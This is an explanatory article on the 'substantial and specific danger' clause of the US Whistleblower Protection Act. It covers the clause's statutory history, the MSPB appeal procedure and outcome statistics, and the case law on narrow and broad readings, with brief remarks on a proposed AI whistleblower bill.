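# The "substantial and specific danger" standard in US whistleblower law, and its use for AI

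## What the statute protects and how a claim is decided

The "substantial and specific danger" standard in United States employment law protects one kind of disclosure by federal employees. An agency may not punish an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress wrote the phrase in 1978, in the first statute to protect civil servants against reprisals for whistleblowing. It kept the phrase in the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA) of 1989, which it strengthened in 2012. Most interpretation of the standard has come from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB, or the Board), which decides federal employees' appeals, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most of the Board's decisions. A police chief, an air marshal and many hospital doctors have relied on the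 phrase in cases before them.

Legislators have since adapted the phrase for artificial intelligence. The WPA covers dangers to "public health or safety". The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AI WPA), a bipartisan federal bill introduced in May 2025 to protect people who work on AI, covers dangers to "public safety, public health, or national security". The federal employment decisions that lawyers would cite in an AI case all interpret the WPA's wording, which does not include national security in its danger clause.

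### The five categories

The protection stands in section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. An official with power over personnel may not take, withhold or threaten a personnel action because of "any disclosure of information" that an employee or job applicant "reasonably believes evidences" at least one of five things:

- "any violation of any law, rule, or regulation";
- "gross mismanagement", which in the Board's case law means a management decision that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to do its work;
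- "a gross waste of funds", or spending far out of proportion to what the government could expect to get for it;
- "an abuse of authority", the arbitrary use of official power to injure somebody or to benefit the official or a favoured person;
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

A disclosure that fits any of these categories is, with some exceptions, a protected disclosure. The danger category matters because it does not require a violation of law. If a federal dam breaches an inspection rule, an engineer there can report a violation and rely on the first category. But the dam might meet every rule in force while the engineer has measurements suggesting that it will fail in the next big flood. Nobody has broken a law, wasted money or abused power, so only the danger standard protects the engineer's warning, unless the managers have behaved badly enough for gross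 mismanagement. Such cases are most likely where regulation has not kept up with a technology, which helps explain why the drafters of AI bills took an interest in the phrase.

A reported danger need not involve a breach of law, but it must be both substantial and specific. Courts judge that mainly by the Chambers factors: how likely the harm is, when it may occur and how serious it would be. The statute sets no minimum seriousness for a reported breach of law, since it covers "any violation".

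Secrecy rules narrow the protection for all five categories. If a statute specifically prohibits a disclosure, or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs, the employee cannot safely give the information to the press. The safe recipients are the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that investigates reprisal complaints, an inspector general, another official designated by the agency head, and in some cases Congress. Criticism of a lawful policy choice falls outside the statutory definition of a "disclosure" unless the employee reasonably believes that it shows something in one of the five categories.

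The WPA covers little beyond the federal civil service. It does not cover employees of private companies, who make up most of the people who build AI. Within government, the Code excludes the FBI (which has its own rules), the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence bodies, as well as posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". That last exclusion grew in 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, created a class of posts called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff who influence policy. According to MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), employees who move into these posts lose the statutory whistleblower protections, although OPM has directed agencies to write their own. Those employees could well include officials who advise on AI policy.

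### The words since 1978

Before 1978, no federal statute dealt specifically with reprisals against civil servants who exposed wrongdoing. Senator Patrick Leahy and his staff studied the problem that year and found the courts reluctant to step in, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010). Congress responded with the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which contained the "substantial and specific danger" clause and created the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) to act as a kind of prosecutor. OSC was at first part of the Board.

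The arrangement worked badly. Only OSC could bring a standalone reprisal case to the Board. An employee could raise reprisal only as a defence when appealing a dismissal or another serious penalty. By 1989, OSC had not brought a reprisal case on a whistleblower's behalf since 1979. A Senate committee later recalled a former Special Counsel's advice to whistleblowers: "Don't put your head up, because it will get blown off." The 1989 Act made OSC a separate agency and gave employees an individual right of action, which let them take reprisal claims to the Board themselves.

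Congress also changed the wording around the danger clause but left the clause itself unaltered. The 1978 text protected disclosures of "mismanagement", and the 1989 Act added "gross". The first category read "a violation" in Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994) and became "any violation" with the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which also overturned several court rulings that had narrowed the range of protected disclosures. A ruling from the 1990s on what makes a danger "specific" therefore concerns the same words that are in force now, and any widening or narrowing of their interpretation since then has come mostly from judges.

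### From complaint to court

A claim begins with a personnel action. The Code's list of these includes appointments, promotions, transfers, discipline, performance evaluations, decisions about pay, orders for psychiatric testing, the enforcement of nondisclosure agreements, and any other significant change in duties or working conditions. The list leaves out some things that hurt whistleblowers, such as coldness from colleagues. It also leaves out the loss of a security clearance, as MSPB pointed out in 2010, even though an employee who loses a clearance may also lose the job.

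The employee normally complains to OSC first. OSC can investigate, press the agency to correct the problem, or take the case to the Board, and many agencies settle at this stage. If OSC closes the file without seeking a remedy, or 120 days pass, the employee may file an individual right of action appeal with the Board. The appeal can cover only what the employee raised with OSC. In *Abutalib v. MSPB* (2025), a physician at the Veterans Health Administration argued that her earlier discrimination complaint had contained whistleblowing disclosures. The Federal Circuit held that, even if it had, the Board could not hear them because she had not raised them in her complaint to OSC. An employee who describes a danger to OSC only in outline runs a similar risk.

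An employee whom an agency has removed, demoted or suspended for more than 14 days can also appeal directly to the Board and argue reprisal as a defence, without going to OSC first. This route may be getting narrower, because four regulations that OPM completed in July 2026 move several types of appeal from the Board to OPM (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). The individual right of action rests on statute, so an employee whose direct appeal moves to OPM should still be able to reach the Board through OSC, though with a longer wait.

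At the Board, an administrative judge in a regional office hears the case and issues an initial decision. Either side may petition the Board's members in Washington to review it. The next appeal goes to a federal appeals court. For most of the WPA's history that could only be the Federal Circuit, whose rulings bind the Board, which is why so much of the law on the danger standard comes from one court. The 2012 Act opened the other federal circuits to whistleblower cases for a trial period, and Congress made the change permanent in 2018. The other circuits are not bound by the Federal Circuit's precedents, so courts could now disagree about what "substantial and specific" means.

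### What each side must prove

Before any hearing, the judge decides whether the Board has jurisdiction. At this stage the employee must only make a nonfrivolous allegation, not prove it. The allegation must be plausible and detailed enough that, if true, it would show that a protected disclosure contributed to a personnel action. A bare assertion is not enough. In *Sadler v. Department of the Army* (2025), the Federal Circuit agreed with the Board that one of the employee's two complaints was too vague and conclusory to meet this standard.

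On the merits, the employee must prove the same elements by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. As precedent, a court's rejection of an account of danger at the first stage is much more informative about where the danger standard lies than a finding that the account is nonfrivolous. A rejection means the employee would lose even if every factual detail were true, while a nonfrivolous finding sends the case to a hearing and leaves open whether the disclosure was protected.

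An employee's belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily learn, could reasonably conclude that the government's actions are evidence of the wrongdoing or danger. The Federal Circuit set out this test in *Lachance v. White* (1999), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 2012. Sincerity alone does not meet the test, but a reasonable belief need not turn out to be correct.

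The statutory version of this test refers to "the actions of the Government". The phrase causes no difficulty in most danger claims, because they concern the agency's own hospital, aircraft or staffing. It could matter more when a civil servant learns of a danger in a private company's product, such as an AI model. The employee would probably have to connect that danger to something the government did or failed to do.

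The employee must next prove that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the personnel action, though it need not have been a large one. Under section 1221(e), the employee can prove this with circumstantial evidence that the official who acted knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to infer a link. The Board has often accepted gaps of a year or more.

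The burden then moves to the agency. It escapes liability if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action had the employee kept quiet. Evidence of that quality leaves the judge with a firm belief, so the agency carries a heavier burden than the employee did. Judges weigh the defence with three factors from *Carr v. Social Security Administration*, a Federal Circuit decision of 1999:

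1. the strength of the agency's evidence for its action;
2. the existence and strength of any motive to retaliate among the officials involved in the decision;
3. how the agency treats employees who did similar things and were not whistleblowers.

The agency does not have to win on all three factors, and a strong showing on the first can be enough. In *Biswas v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2025), an employee made her disclosures in emails to the head of the department, and the Board treated those emails as insubordination. The Federal Circuit held that this was wrong because the WPA protects reports outside the chain of command. She still lost, because the court found that the Board had enough other evidence that the department would have ended her appointment anyway.

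In Aimee Karnes's appeal, the administrative judge took the questions in the usual order, according to an MSPB opinion. The judge found that Karnes had gone to OSC before appealing, that her reassignment was a personnel action, and that her earlier complaint to OSC had contributed to it. The judge then considered the agency's defence and rejected it. Because the protected act was the complaint to OSC, the judge did not need to decide whether Karnes had disclosed a danger or anything else in the five categories. Paragraph (9) of section 2302(b) protects such acts separately, and employees often plead it alongside paragraph (8).

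### Outcomes, and the Board today

In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the Board received 20,335 initial appeals, about four times its normal load, as agencies dismissed probationary staff and cut jobs. MSPB's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026) lists 788 that included a whistleblower reprisal claim. The regional offices decided 944 appeals with such claims that year, 605 of them under the individual right of action (the annual report lists 512 instead of 605). Most of the 944 ended without a ruling on the merits. Of the 605, judges dismissed 45 because the employee had not first gone through OSC and 131 on other grounds. They dismissed another 159 but allowed refiling.

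Judges reached the merits in 175 appeals with a claim under paragraph (8), which contains the danger standard. Those claims ended as follows.

| Outcome of the paragraph (8) claim | Individual right of action | Direct appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprisal found | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Agency would have acted anyway | 49 | 25 | 74 |
| No protected disclosure | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| No contributing factor | 24 | 10 | 34 |
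| No personnel action | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Withdrawn or other | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All | 118 | 57 | 175 |

Employees thus won about 3 percent of these claims. That figure understates what employees gain from the system, because the parties settled 156 of the 944 appeals, other disputes end at OSC, and a judge can reverse an employee's dismissal for lack of proof while rejecting the claim of reprisal. Still, the table suggests that a generous definition of danger would not protect most whistleblowers. Far more claims failed because of the agency's defence than for lack of a protected disclosure, and a judge should consider that defence only after finding that a protected disclosure contributed to the action.

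These figures don't separate out danger claims, because MSPB sorts claims by paragraph and outcome and does not record which of the five categories an employee invoked. Some of the 43 failed disclosures presumably concerned dangers that a judge thought too remote or too vague. Some of the 131 dismissals on other grounds probably did too, since those could include cases without a nonfrivolous allegation. The published numbers don't show how many there were, or whether danger claims succeed more or less often than reports of lawbreaking.

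Review by the Board's members has been unreliable for years. The Board lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022 and lost its quorum again in April 2025, after President Trump fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member. It could not rule on petitions until late October, and about 1,037 cases were waiting at headquarters at the end of September. The Supreme Court has since declined to review the firing, a day after holding that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

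MSPB's *Board Members* page now lists two members: James Woodruff, who joined in October 2025 and became chairman in August 2026, and Henry Kerner, the vice chairman. Both are Republicans and the third seat is vacant, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. The Senate confirmed a new Special Counsel, Charles Baldis, to run OSC.

Because the Board has two members, a single recusal prevents it from deciding a case. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found in April that one member had stepped aside in about 40 percent of the appeals from judges' decisions since the quorum returned, so the judge's decision stood by default. Kerner accounted for more than 100 of these recusals, nearly all in whistleblower cases, because he was Special Counsel from 2017 to 2023 and the complaints had often passed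 through his office. A spokesman for the Board replied that many of the recusals came from the backlog and that the rate was not typical. That is plausible, since the cases from Kerner's years at OSC will run out.

The Board's members have had few chances to set precedent on whistleblowing. By April they had issued six precedential decisions across all subjects, and the orders that follow a recusal set no precedent. The appeals courts also seldom overturn the Board. In fiscal 2025, the Federal Circuit affirmed 91 percent of the Board decisions it reviewed on the merits. For now, a federal employee who reports a new kind of danger, such as one from an AI system, will most likely have the claim decided by a single administrative judge who applies the older cases.

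## The narrow reading: keeping out general complaints and remote risks

Many of those older cases read the danger standard narrowly, requiring an employee to identify a particular hazard and give facts that make serious harm likely. General complaints about an agency's priorities don't meet the standard, and neither do fears about what might go wrong one day. Agencies argue for this narrow reading when employees appeal, Justice Department lawyers defend it in the Federal Circuit, and many panels of the Board and the court have adopted it.

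### Two examples from 1978

The narrow reading starts from a passage on page 21 of a 1978 report by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (S. Rep. 95-969) on the bill that became the Civil Service Reform Act. The committee wanted to protect only disclosures of dangers that are "both substantial and specific", and it gave two hypothetical examples. It would not protect an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employee who complains that the agency "is not doing enough to protect the environment", but it would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate.

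Judges have cited these examples ever since. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), or Chambers 2008, the Federal Circuit quoted the passage and called it "often-quoted".

Both examples concern serious subjects, since pollution kills people too, but the engineer identifies a fault in a particular machine. Somebody can inspect the cooling system, whereas a complaint that an agency is "not doing enough" gives an inspector nothing specific to check. The distinction is sensible, but the committee chose two easy cases. Its examples don't settle the case of an EPA toxicologist who says that the legal limit for one named chemical is too high and has the measurements to support this. The toxicologist is criticising the agency for doing too little and also reporting a particular hazard.

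### Complaints with no particular hazard

In *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997), the Merit Systems Protection Board turned the EPA example into a rule. An employee had complained that a planned reorganisation of the department raised safety and health problems. According to Chairman Neil McPhie's concurring opinion in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2009), the employee had not made "a single reference to any particular hazard", and the Board thought his claims did "not even rise to the level of vagueness". The Board held that the complaint was not protected. Its rule, which Chambers 2008 later quoted, denies protection to complaints about a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that has no connection with "any particular person, place, or thing".

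On those facts Sazinski would lose under almost any reading of the statute. The peril he described was ill-defined, so the Board did not need the words "negligible" and "remote" to reject it. Read literally, the rule excludes a remote peril only if the peril involves no particular person, place or thing. A warning about one named dam would not be excluded, even if the dam were unlikely to fail soon. Agencies tend to cite the adjectives, which support a stricter rule than the whole sentence does.

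Other decisions that McPhie collected show that naming an object may not be enough. In *Mogyorossy v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), a security guard complained that he could load only three shells into a gun that held four. The Board found this too speculative even to give it jurisdiction, because he described neither a past incident nor facts from which anyone could predict a particular future one. In *Smart v. Department of the Army* (2005), another guard objected to poor training, again without saying what harm had resulted or was likely to result. In *Prescott v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1981), an employee complained that a research institute had dropped child abuse and neglect from its mission, but did not say how the change would affect anyone.

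McPhie's explanation of these results is probably the fairest statement of the narrow reading. On this account, the employees lost because they gave neither a concrete example of past harm nor detailed facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect future harm. An employee can therefore win before anyone is injured if the facts are strong enough.

### The suicide watch room

The leading court decision on the narrow side is the Federal Circuit's *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999). Richard Herman was the chief clinical psychologist at a federal prison camp on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where he ran the suicide prevention programme. The camp had no suicide watch room, but an informal agreement let it use a room at the base hospital. In July 1997 Herman sent the associate warden a memorandum urging the camp to put the agreement in writing or consider making its own room. That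 September the prison service moved him to a staff psychologist's post at the same grade at another Florida prison, and he claimed reprisal.

An administrative judge dismissed his appeal without a hearing, the Board declined to review the dismissal, and the Federal Circuit affirmed it. The court's main reason was that the camp already had a designated room. Herman did not say that the room was inadequate, and he objected only to the informality of the arrangement with the hospital. By his own account, there might be a danger if someone "dropped the ball". The court's second reason was that the camp had not placed an inmate on suicide watch for at least three years, and Herman had not identified anyone who needed the room or shown a "specific and substantial likelihood" that anyone would.

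The court reached this result even though it accepted all of Herman's allegations as true. GovExec's *Legal Briefs* (1999), a weekly column on employment cases read by federal managers, reported that the court had found the possible harm "too speculative" and told readers not to assume that the law protects every kind of whistleblowing.

Later courts have made Herman sound stricter than it was. Chambers 2008 summarised it as holding that disclosing a danger "only potentially arising in the future" is unprotected. Those words are not in the 1999 opinion, where the judges asked whether there was a substantial likelihood that somebody would need the room in future. That question makes sense only if future need can count. The judges in Chambers 2008 cannot have meant their summary literally, because in the next paragraph they wrote that harm likely in the near future weighs in favour of protection.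 An agency that quotes only the summary therefore relies on a rule that neither opinion really supports.

The Federal Circuit still cites Herman, though how far the case governs warnings about future harm is a separate question. In *Etzel v. EPA* (2024), the court ruled against a paediatrician who had directed EPA's Office of Children's Health Protection. It cited Herman alongside a 2017 decision about the government's declining ability to detect nuclear blasts in space. The employee in that case lost because they had not shown that harm was "more than a possibility" at some undefined future time.

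### What the two adjectives exclude

The best argument for a strict filter comes from the text. Congress could have protected reports of any danger, much as the statute now covers "any violation" of law. Instead it required the danger to be both "substantial" and "specific". The EPA critic may be talking about an enormous danger, but a judge who protected every sincere worry about a serious subject would ignore the word "specific". Protecting every precisely described danger would ignore "substantial", and would cover an employee who reports a loose carpet tile in a named corridor.

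The text gives less support to the claim that the danger must be close in time. Neither "substantial" nor "specific" refers to time, and a fault in a particular bridge is just as specific if the bridge will stand for another ten years. The text better supports a requirement that the danger be likely, since few people would call a danger substantial if it could hurt anyone only after a string of improbable events. In Chambers 2008, though, the Federal Circuit treated both likelihood and timing as part of what makes a danger specific.

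The committee's example of the engineer counts against requiring proof of injury. An inadequate cooling system may have hurt nobody when the engineer reports it. The reactor might run for years without trouble, and people outside the plant would be harmed only if the cooling failed badly enough to release radioactive material. The committee still treated the allegation as protected, and its example mentions no past accident or date for a future one.

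The Herman opinion quotes another passage from the same report that supports the same conclusion. The committee listed the kinds of people the law should protect, including a nuclear engineer "who questions the safety of certain nuclear plants". The judges reasonably cited this passage to show that Congress had large matters in mind, not trivial ones. But an engineer who questions a plant's safety is normally warning of an accident, not reporting one. The committee went on to call such people "conscientious civil servants" who deserve protection from "bureaucratic harassment and intimidation" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 1998).

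The weakest part of Herman, compared with the reactor example, is the remark about three years without a suicide watch. Safety arrangements exist for rare events. A reactor can easily go three years without an emergency, and a report of bad cooling would still not be speculation. The three years at Eglin are some evidence of how often the camp needed the room, but almost no evidence of what would happen when it was needed.

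The court's main reason is much stronger. The engineer alleges a fault in the cooling system, whereas Herman alleged no fault in the room and gave no instance of the hospital refusing an inmate. If he had written that the hospital had twice refused inmates from the camp, his memorandum would have been much more like the engineer's report, even if no inmate had yet died. So the result in Herman can be right without any general rule against warnings about the future.

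### Risk in ordinary decisions

Defenders of the narrow reading also argue from how government works. The Merit Systems Protection Board made this argument most fully in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2006), when it ruled against a police chief who had told a newspaper that her force was stretched too thin. The Federal Circuit vacated that part of the ruling in 2008 because the Board had taken its test from *White v. Department of the Air Force*, a case about gross mismanagement, but the Board's reasons are worth considering apart from the test.

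The Board pointed out that public money is limited and that law enforcement "is not, and cannot be, omnipresent". Every day, officials make choices that expose people to more risk in one place and less in another, such as assigning an officer to guard a monument instead of patrolling a parkway. If employees could gain protection by describing the risks of any choice they disagreed with, most arguments over budgets would become whistleblowing. The Board thought that Congress meant to protect people who reveal "waste, fraud, abuse, or similar wrongdoing", not people trying to build support for a position in a policy debate.

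The factual premise is hard to dispute. The judges in Chambers 2008 rejected the Board's test but agreed that dividing a police budget is a "quintessential management decision", and that any such decision could be said to create some risk to the public.

Barbara Sapin, the Board member who dissented in 2006, replied that policy is "routinely involved in public safety matters", so an exception for policy choices could remove virtually every safety disclosure from the law. The committee's reactor example illustrates her point, although she did not use it this way. Deciding how much cooling is enough involves a trade-off between cost and safety, and the engineer works for the reactor's regulator. The engineer disagrees with a policy choice, or at least with its result, and need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The Board's phrase about waste, fraud and abuse describes the statute's other categories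 better than it describes the danger category.

The Board also made the narrower point that officials had studied the risk and knowingly accepted it. Officials learn less from a warning about a risk they already know, but the danger is no smaller. Sapin observed that even the most thorough study cannot rule out a substantial and specific danger, and that Congress had not asked the Board to judge whether policies were wise or well considered. If the whistleblower is protected, the agency can still keep its patrol plan and only loses the power to punish the person who described the plan's effects. The argument from trade-offs is therefore a good reason for judges to insist on facts about a particular danger, but a poor reason to reject a danger because officials knowingly accepted it.

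### Room for managers to manage

Courts also have a more practical worry, that broad protection would make it harder to supervise employees. In 2006 the Board repeated an earlier Federal Circuit warning that whistleblower protection is not "a weapon in arguments over policy or a shield for insubordinate conduct". The court in *Herman* quoted *Frederick v. Department of Justice* (1996), in which an employee had reported a Border Patrol agent for crossing into Mexico without permission. The *Frederick* court feared that if supervisors had to expect a complaint over "every trivial lapse", they would stop giving honest appraisals, and poor performers would gain protection as a result.

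That worry is realistic. An employee who expects a bad review can write a memorandum about safety the week before. If the memorandum counts as a protected disclosure, the agency may well have to meet a heavy burden of proof to defend the review. A strict danger standard prevents this by denying the memorandum protection unless it discloses a substantial and specific danger.

But Frederick concerned an alleged breach of law, as did the part of Herman that quoted it, which was about officials photocopying a telephone log. A substantial danger is not a trivial lapse by a supervisor. Agencies can also defend themselves against a poor performer who made a good disclosure by proving that they would have taken the same action without it, and they often succeed.

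Supporters of the filter can answer that this defence helps only after a slow and costly hearing, whereas a threshold ruling can end a weak case in a few months. That is probably the strongest practical argument for the narrow reading. But threshold rulings also end some cases before anybody has asked why the agency acted. Prison officials had been investigating Herman over his alleged unauthorised use of the telephone, and either that investigation or the memorandum might have explained his transfer. Because the judge dismissed his appeal at the threshold, the prison service never had to show which it was.

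## The broad reading: protecting warnings before anyone is hurt

Dismissals like Herman's most affect employees who speak up early, because they have no injuries to point to. The broad reading of the danger standard would protect more of them. An employee would still have to identify a particular hazard and give good reasons for thinking it serious, but would not have to wait for an accident or show that one was about to happen.

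Whistleblower groups and employee unions have taken part in these cases. A lawyer from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a whistleblower group, represented Teresa Chambers, the police chief in the Board's 2006 ruling, in her second appeal to the Federal Circuit. The National Treasury Employees Union argued in that appeal as a friend of the court.

### The case for early protection

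The argument for the broad reading starts from the word "danger". A gas leak is dangerous before anyone lights a match, and the statute requires only that the employee reasonably believe the information is evidence of a danger. If Congress had wanted to protect only reports of injuries, it could easily have said so.

A rule that protected warnings only after someone was hurt would also reward silence. An inspector who found a cracked valve would be safer from dismissal if he kept quiet until it burst, when the warning would be useless. The Senate committee behind the 1989 Act instead wanted disclosures to "be encouraged" and wrote that the Board and the courts "should not erect barriers" to them. *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill that strengthened the law, repeats that passage with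 approval and adds that people who know of problems at airports, borders and nuclear facilities must be able to reveal them without fear.

The same report cites a 1984 Board finding that the 1978 Act had not changed the number of whistleblowers, and that a growing share of employees who saw wrongdoing said nothing because they feared reprisal. The committee concluded that employees need to know beforehand that protection is "extremely broad". Employees who want to report a broken regulation can usually look it up first, but those who want to report a danger have no way to check how likely a judge will think an accident is.

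These arguments make it hard to defend a rule that requires an injury first. They help less in deciding how probable the harm must be, because even a very generous judge has to set the threshold above zero. The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), or Chambers 2010, summarizes where judges had set it. The court wrote that employees had succeeded when they gave specifics of harm that had already happened or described "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". It cited two decisions of each kind.

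### When people were already ill

In *Wojcicki v. Department of the Air Force* (1996), an employee who did sandblasting told his supervisor and other managers that something was wrong with a protective device. He believed that he and his coworkers were breathing toxic dust, and that it was making him cough up blood. The Board found the danger substantial because it affected several workers and because the harm he described was serious "by almost any standard", according to MSPB's 2010 report on whistleblower law.

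The Board held that the disclosure was protected even though it was partly a personal health matter and only a few people did the sandblasting. So a danger to a few coworkers can count as a danger to "public health or safety," even if it doesn't threaten the general public.

Wojcicki gives the broad reading less support on the timing of harm, because the employee was already coughing up blood. A workplace safety regulation also covered the sandblasting, and the Board held that his report could qualify as a disclosure of a violation whether or not the danger was substantial and specific.

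In *Woodworth v. Department of the Navy* (2007), Kenneth Woodworth complained that workers who took missiles apart were coming into contact with blast residue containing toxic, caustic and carcinogenic substances. He reported irritation of his skin, eyes and nose, and many sinus infections that he blamed on the residue. The Board held that these allegations were enough to give it jurisdiction.

Woodworth's symptoms were much milder than coughing up blood. The worst consequence he described, cancer, would probably have appeared years later, if at all. His sinus infections mattered mainly as a sign that the residue was getting into people's bodies. In that respect the case is closer to an early warning than the Federal Circuit's summary suggests.

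It is a weak precedent for ultimately winning a case, though. In *Woodworth v. Department of the Navy* (2005), the Federal Circuit granted the Navy's own request for reconsideration because the Board might have confused two personnel actions. Woodworth then won on jurisdiction in 2007 but lost in the end. In *Woodworth v. Department of the Navy* (2009), the Federal Circuit affirmed the Board's decision in one word, without giving reasons, so the ruling doesn't show whether the danger claim failed or something else did.

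### When the harm was still to come

*Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992) is probably the best decision for the broad reading. Braga designed body armour for soldiers. He complained that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat the Army had told him to design for. Soldiers who relied on the armour would therefore be in "grave danger of being killed or maimed". The Board held that his complaint was protected.

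In describing the case, neither MSPB nor the Federal Circuit mentions any soldier whom the armour had failed. The harm also depended on a soldier wearing the armour and then setting off a mine. Braga objected to the Army's own requirement, so armour that met it would still have been dangerous. His warning was specific because he compared two measurable forces, that of the mines and that which the armour had to withstand.

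The Merit Systems Protection Board appears to have reached the merits in Braga. In a later opinion on Daniel Moeller's appeal, a Board member cited Braga for the rule that an employee must prove the elements of a claim by a preponderance of the evidence. The Federal Circuit affirmed the Braga decision in 1993, but its ruling does not bind later panels. Braga probably brought that appeal himself, because an agency that loses before the Board cannot normally go to court. He may therefore have won on the danger standard but lost on another point.

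The Federal Circuit gave the fullest reasoning for the broad reading in *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008). Julie Johnston was a safety manager in the Energy Department office that transports nuclear weapons. In early 2006, her supervisors proposed giving safety management to command safety representatives, who she believed lacked the education and experience for it. She objected to her supervisor and then emailed several people, some outside her branch. She said her supervisors told her she had damaged her reputation "beyond repair".

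Johnston took her concerns to the department's inspector general. Her office ran exercises that simulated attacks on nuclear weapons, often with live fire and explosives, and sometimes in extreme heat or cold. Fog or snow could affect a trainee's sight, footing or control of a weapon. She said trainees and people nearby could be seriously injured if untrained staff reviewed the lesson plans. She cited a serious injury in 2002 and later told OSC about accidents in November 2002, January 2003 and November 2004.

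In March 2006 Johnston received a disciplinary memorandum about the email and a new performance plan that, she alleged, amounted to a demotion. An administrative judge dismissed her appeal for lack of jurisdiction. The judge thought she had not identified a substantial and specific danger and was mostly unhappy about losing duties to people she considered less qualified.

The Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal. It called her disclosures "precise and unambiguous" and found her belief reasonable because of the conditions, the weapons and the earlier accidents. The government argued that her fears were unreasonable because the new staff would receive training and work under a team leader. The court held that she did not have to prove conclusively, at this stage, that the new staff couldn't do the job. She had not even seen the agency's file on her case. The court left questions about her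 motives and credibility for the merits.

Johnston had evidence of harm from past accidents, which showed that the exercises were dangerous, but the new policy could not have caused those accidents. Her claim that less qualified reviewers would make the exercises more dangerous was still a prediction, and the court found it detailed enough to give her a hearing. She was also a specialist whose job was to make such judgments.

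The Johnston ruling is hard to reconcile fully with the court's treatment of Herman, who was also an expert worried about a weak arrangement. The judges contrasted Johnston's disclosures with the trivial rule violations in Herman's case and did not mention the suicide watch room. The best explanation for the different results is that Johnston gave more detail. She described how people could get hurt and gave the dates of past accidents, whereas Herman gave no instance of the hospital arrangement failing.

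Two things limit how far a lawyer can rely on Johnston. First, she won only the right to continue her case, and the court listed several ways she might still lose. Second, the setting plainly impressed the judges, who wrote that few areas are "more fraught with potential peril to public safety than the transport of nuclear weapons". Yet she had warned of danger to people in and near training exercises, not of a weapon being lost in transit. An employee with the same complaint about an agency whose work is less frightening might find the court less receptive.

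A year later the Board went further in *Miller v. Department of Homeland Security* (2009). An employee had disclosed that a machine for detecting explosives in luggage failed 10 percent of the time. According to MSPB, the Board found this a substantial and specific danger because a bomb on an airliner "obviously would be catastrophic". The Board cited the government's elaborate screening measures as evidence that the threat was likely and imminent.

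The second step is weaker than the first. Governments take precautions against many things that seldom happen. By the logic of the second step, the guards' lack of ammunition in Mogyorossy should also have counted as a danger, since the Air Force armed them in case of attack. The two results make more sense if the Board accepted a lower likelihood in Miller because the employee had a measured failure rate as evidence and a disaster could kill everyone on an aircraft.

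Employees sometimes win after a full hearing. In *Aquino v. Department of Homeland Security*, a Merit Systems Protection Board case, an employee raised concerns about the removal of the stanchions that controlled the lines at a screening checkpoint, and the agency dismissed him. An administrative judge found that he had proved a protected disclosure under the danger standard and ordered the agency to reinstate him.

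### What Congress changed in 2012

In four rulings between 1995 and 2001, the Federal Circuit narrowed what counts as a disclosure. An employee could describe a danger well and still lose the case because of who heard the warning, or because giving it was part of the employee's job. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overrode the rules in all four.

| Ruling | What the court left unprotected | Position since 2012 |
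|---|---|---|
| *Horton v. Navy* (1995) | Criticism made directly to the wrongdoer | A participant in the conduct can be the recipient |
| *Willis v. Agriculture* (1998) | Reports made as part of the employee's job | Protected if the agency acted in reprisal |
| *Meuwissen v. Interior* (2000) | Information already publicly known | Earlier disclosure does not remove protection |
| *Huffman v. OPM* (2001) | Telling supervisors about their own misconduct; routine reports through normal channels | Both can qualify, on the terms above |

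The court in Huffman relied on the dictionary meaning of "disclose", which is to reveal something hidden. It reasoned that an employee who tells a supervisor about the supervisor's own conduct therefore discloses nothing, even if the supervisor had not realised that the conduct was wrong.

These rules did particular damage to early warnings. The first people to notice a hazard are often inspectors and safety staff, whose job is to report it. They usually tell their boss first, and the boss often made the decision that worries them. Under Huffman, an employee whose assigned duty was to report wrongdoing gained protection by going outside the normal channels. This encouraged cautious employees to go to the inspector general or a newspaper before their supervisor had a chance to fix the problem.

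PEER publicised one example, in which the Merit Systems Protection Board held that a Navy employee named Laberge was unprotected because he had made his environmental disclosures while doing his job. In another, a 2009 hospital case recounted by the Board, an administrative judge found a safety warning specific enough but refused to protect it because of Meuwissen. The Board had by then softened the Meuwissen rule, so an employee could be protected for adding information that the public lacked and needed to see how serious a known problem was.

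Congress had objected to such narrowing before. The 1989 Act protected "any disclosure", and in 1994 a House committee complained that the Board could not understand that "any" means "any". Senator Daniel Akaka, who wrote the 2012 bill, had championed it for more than a decade, according to EHS Today's *Senate Passes Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act* (2012).

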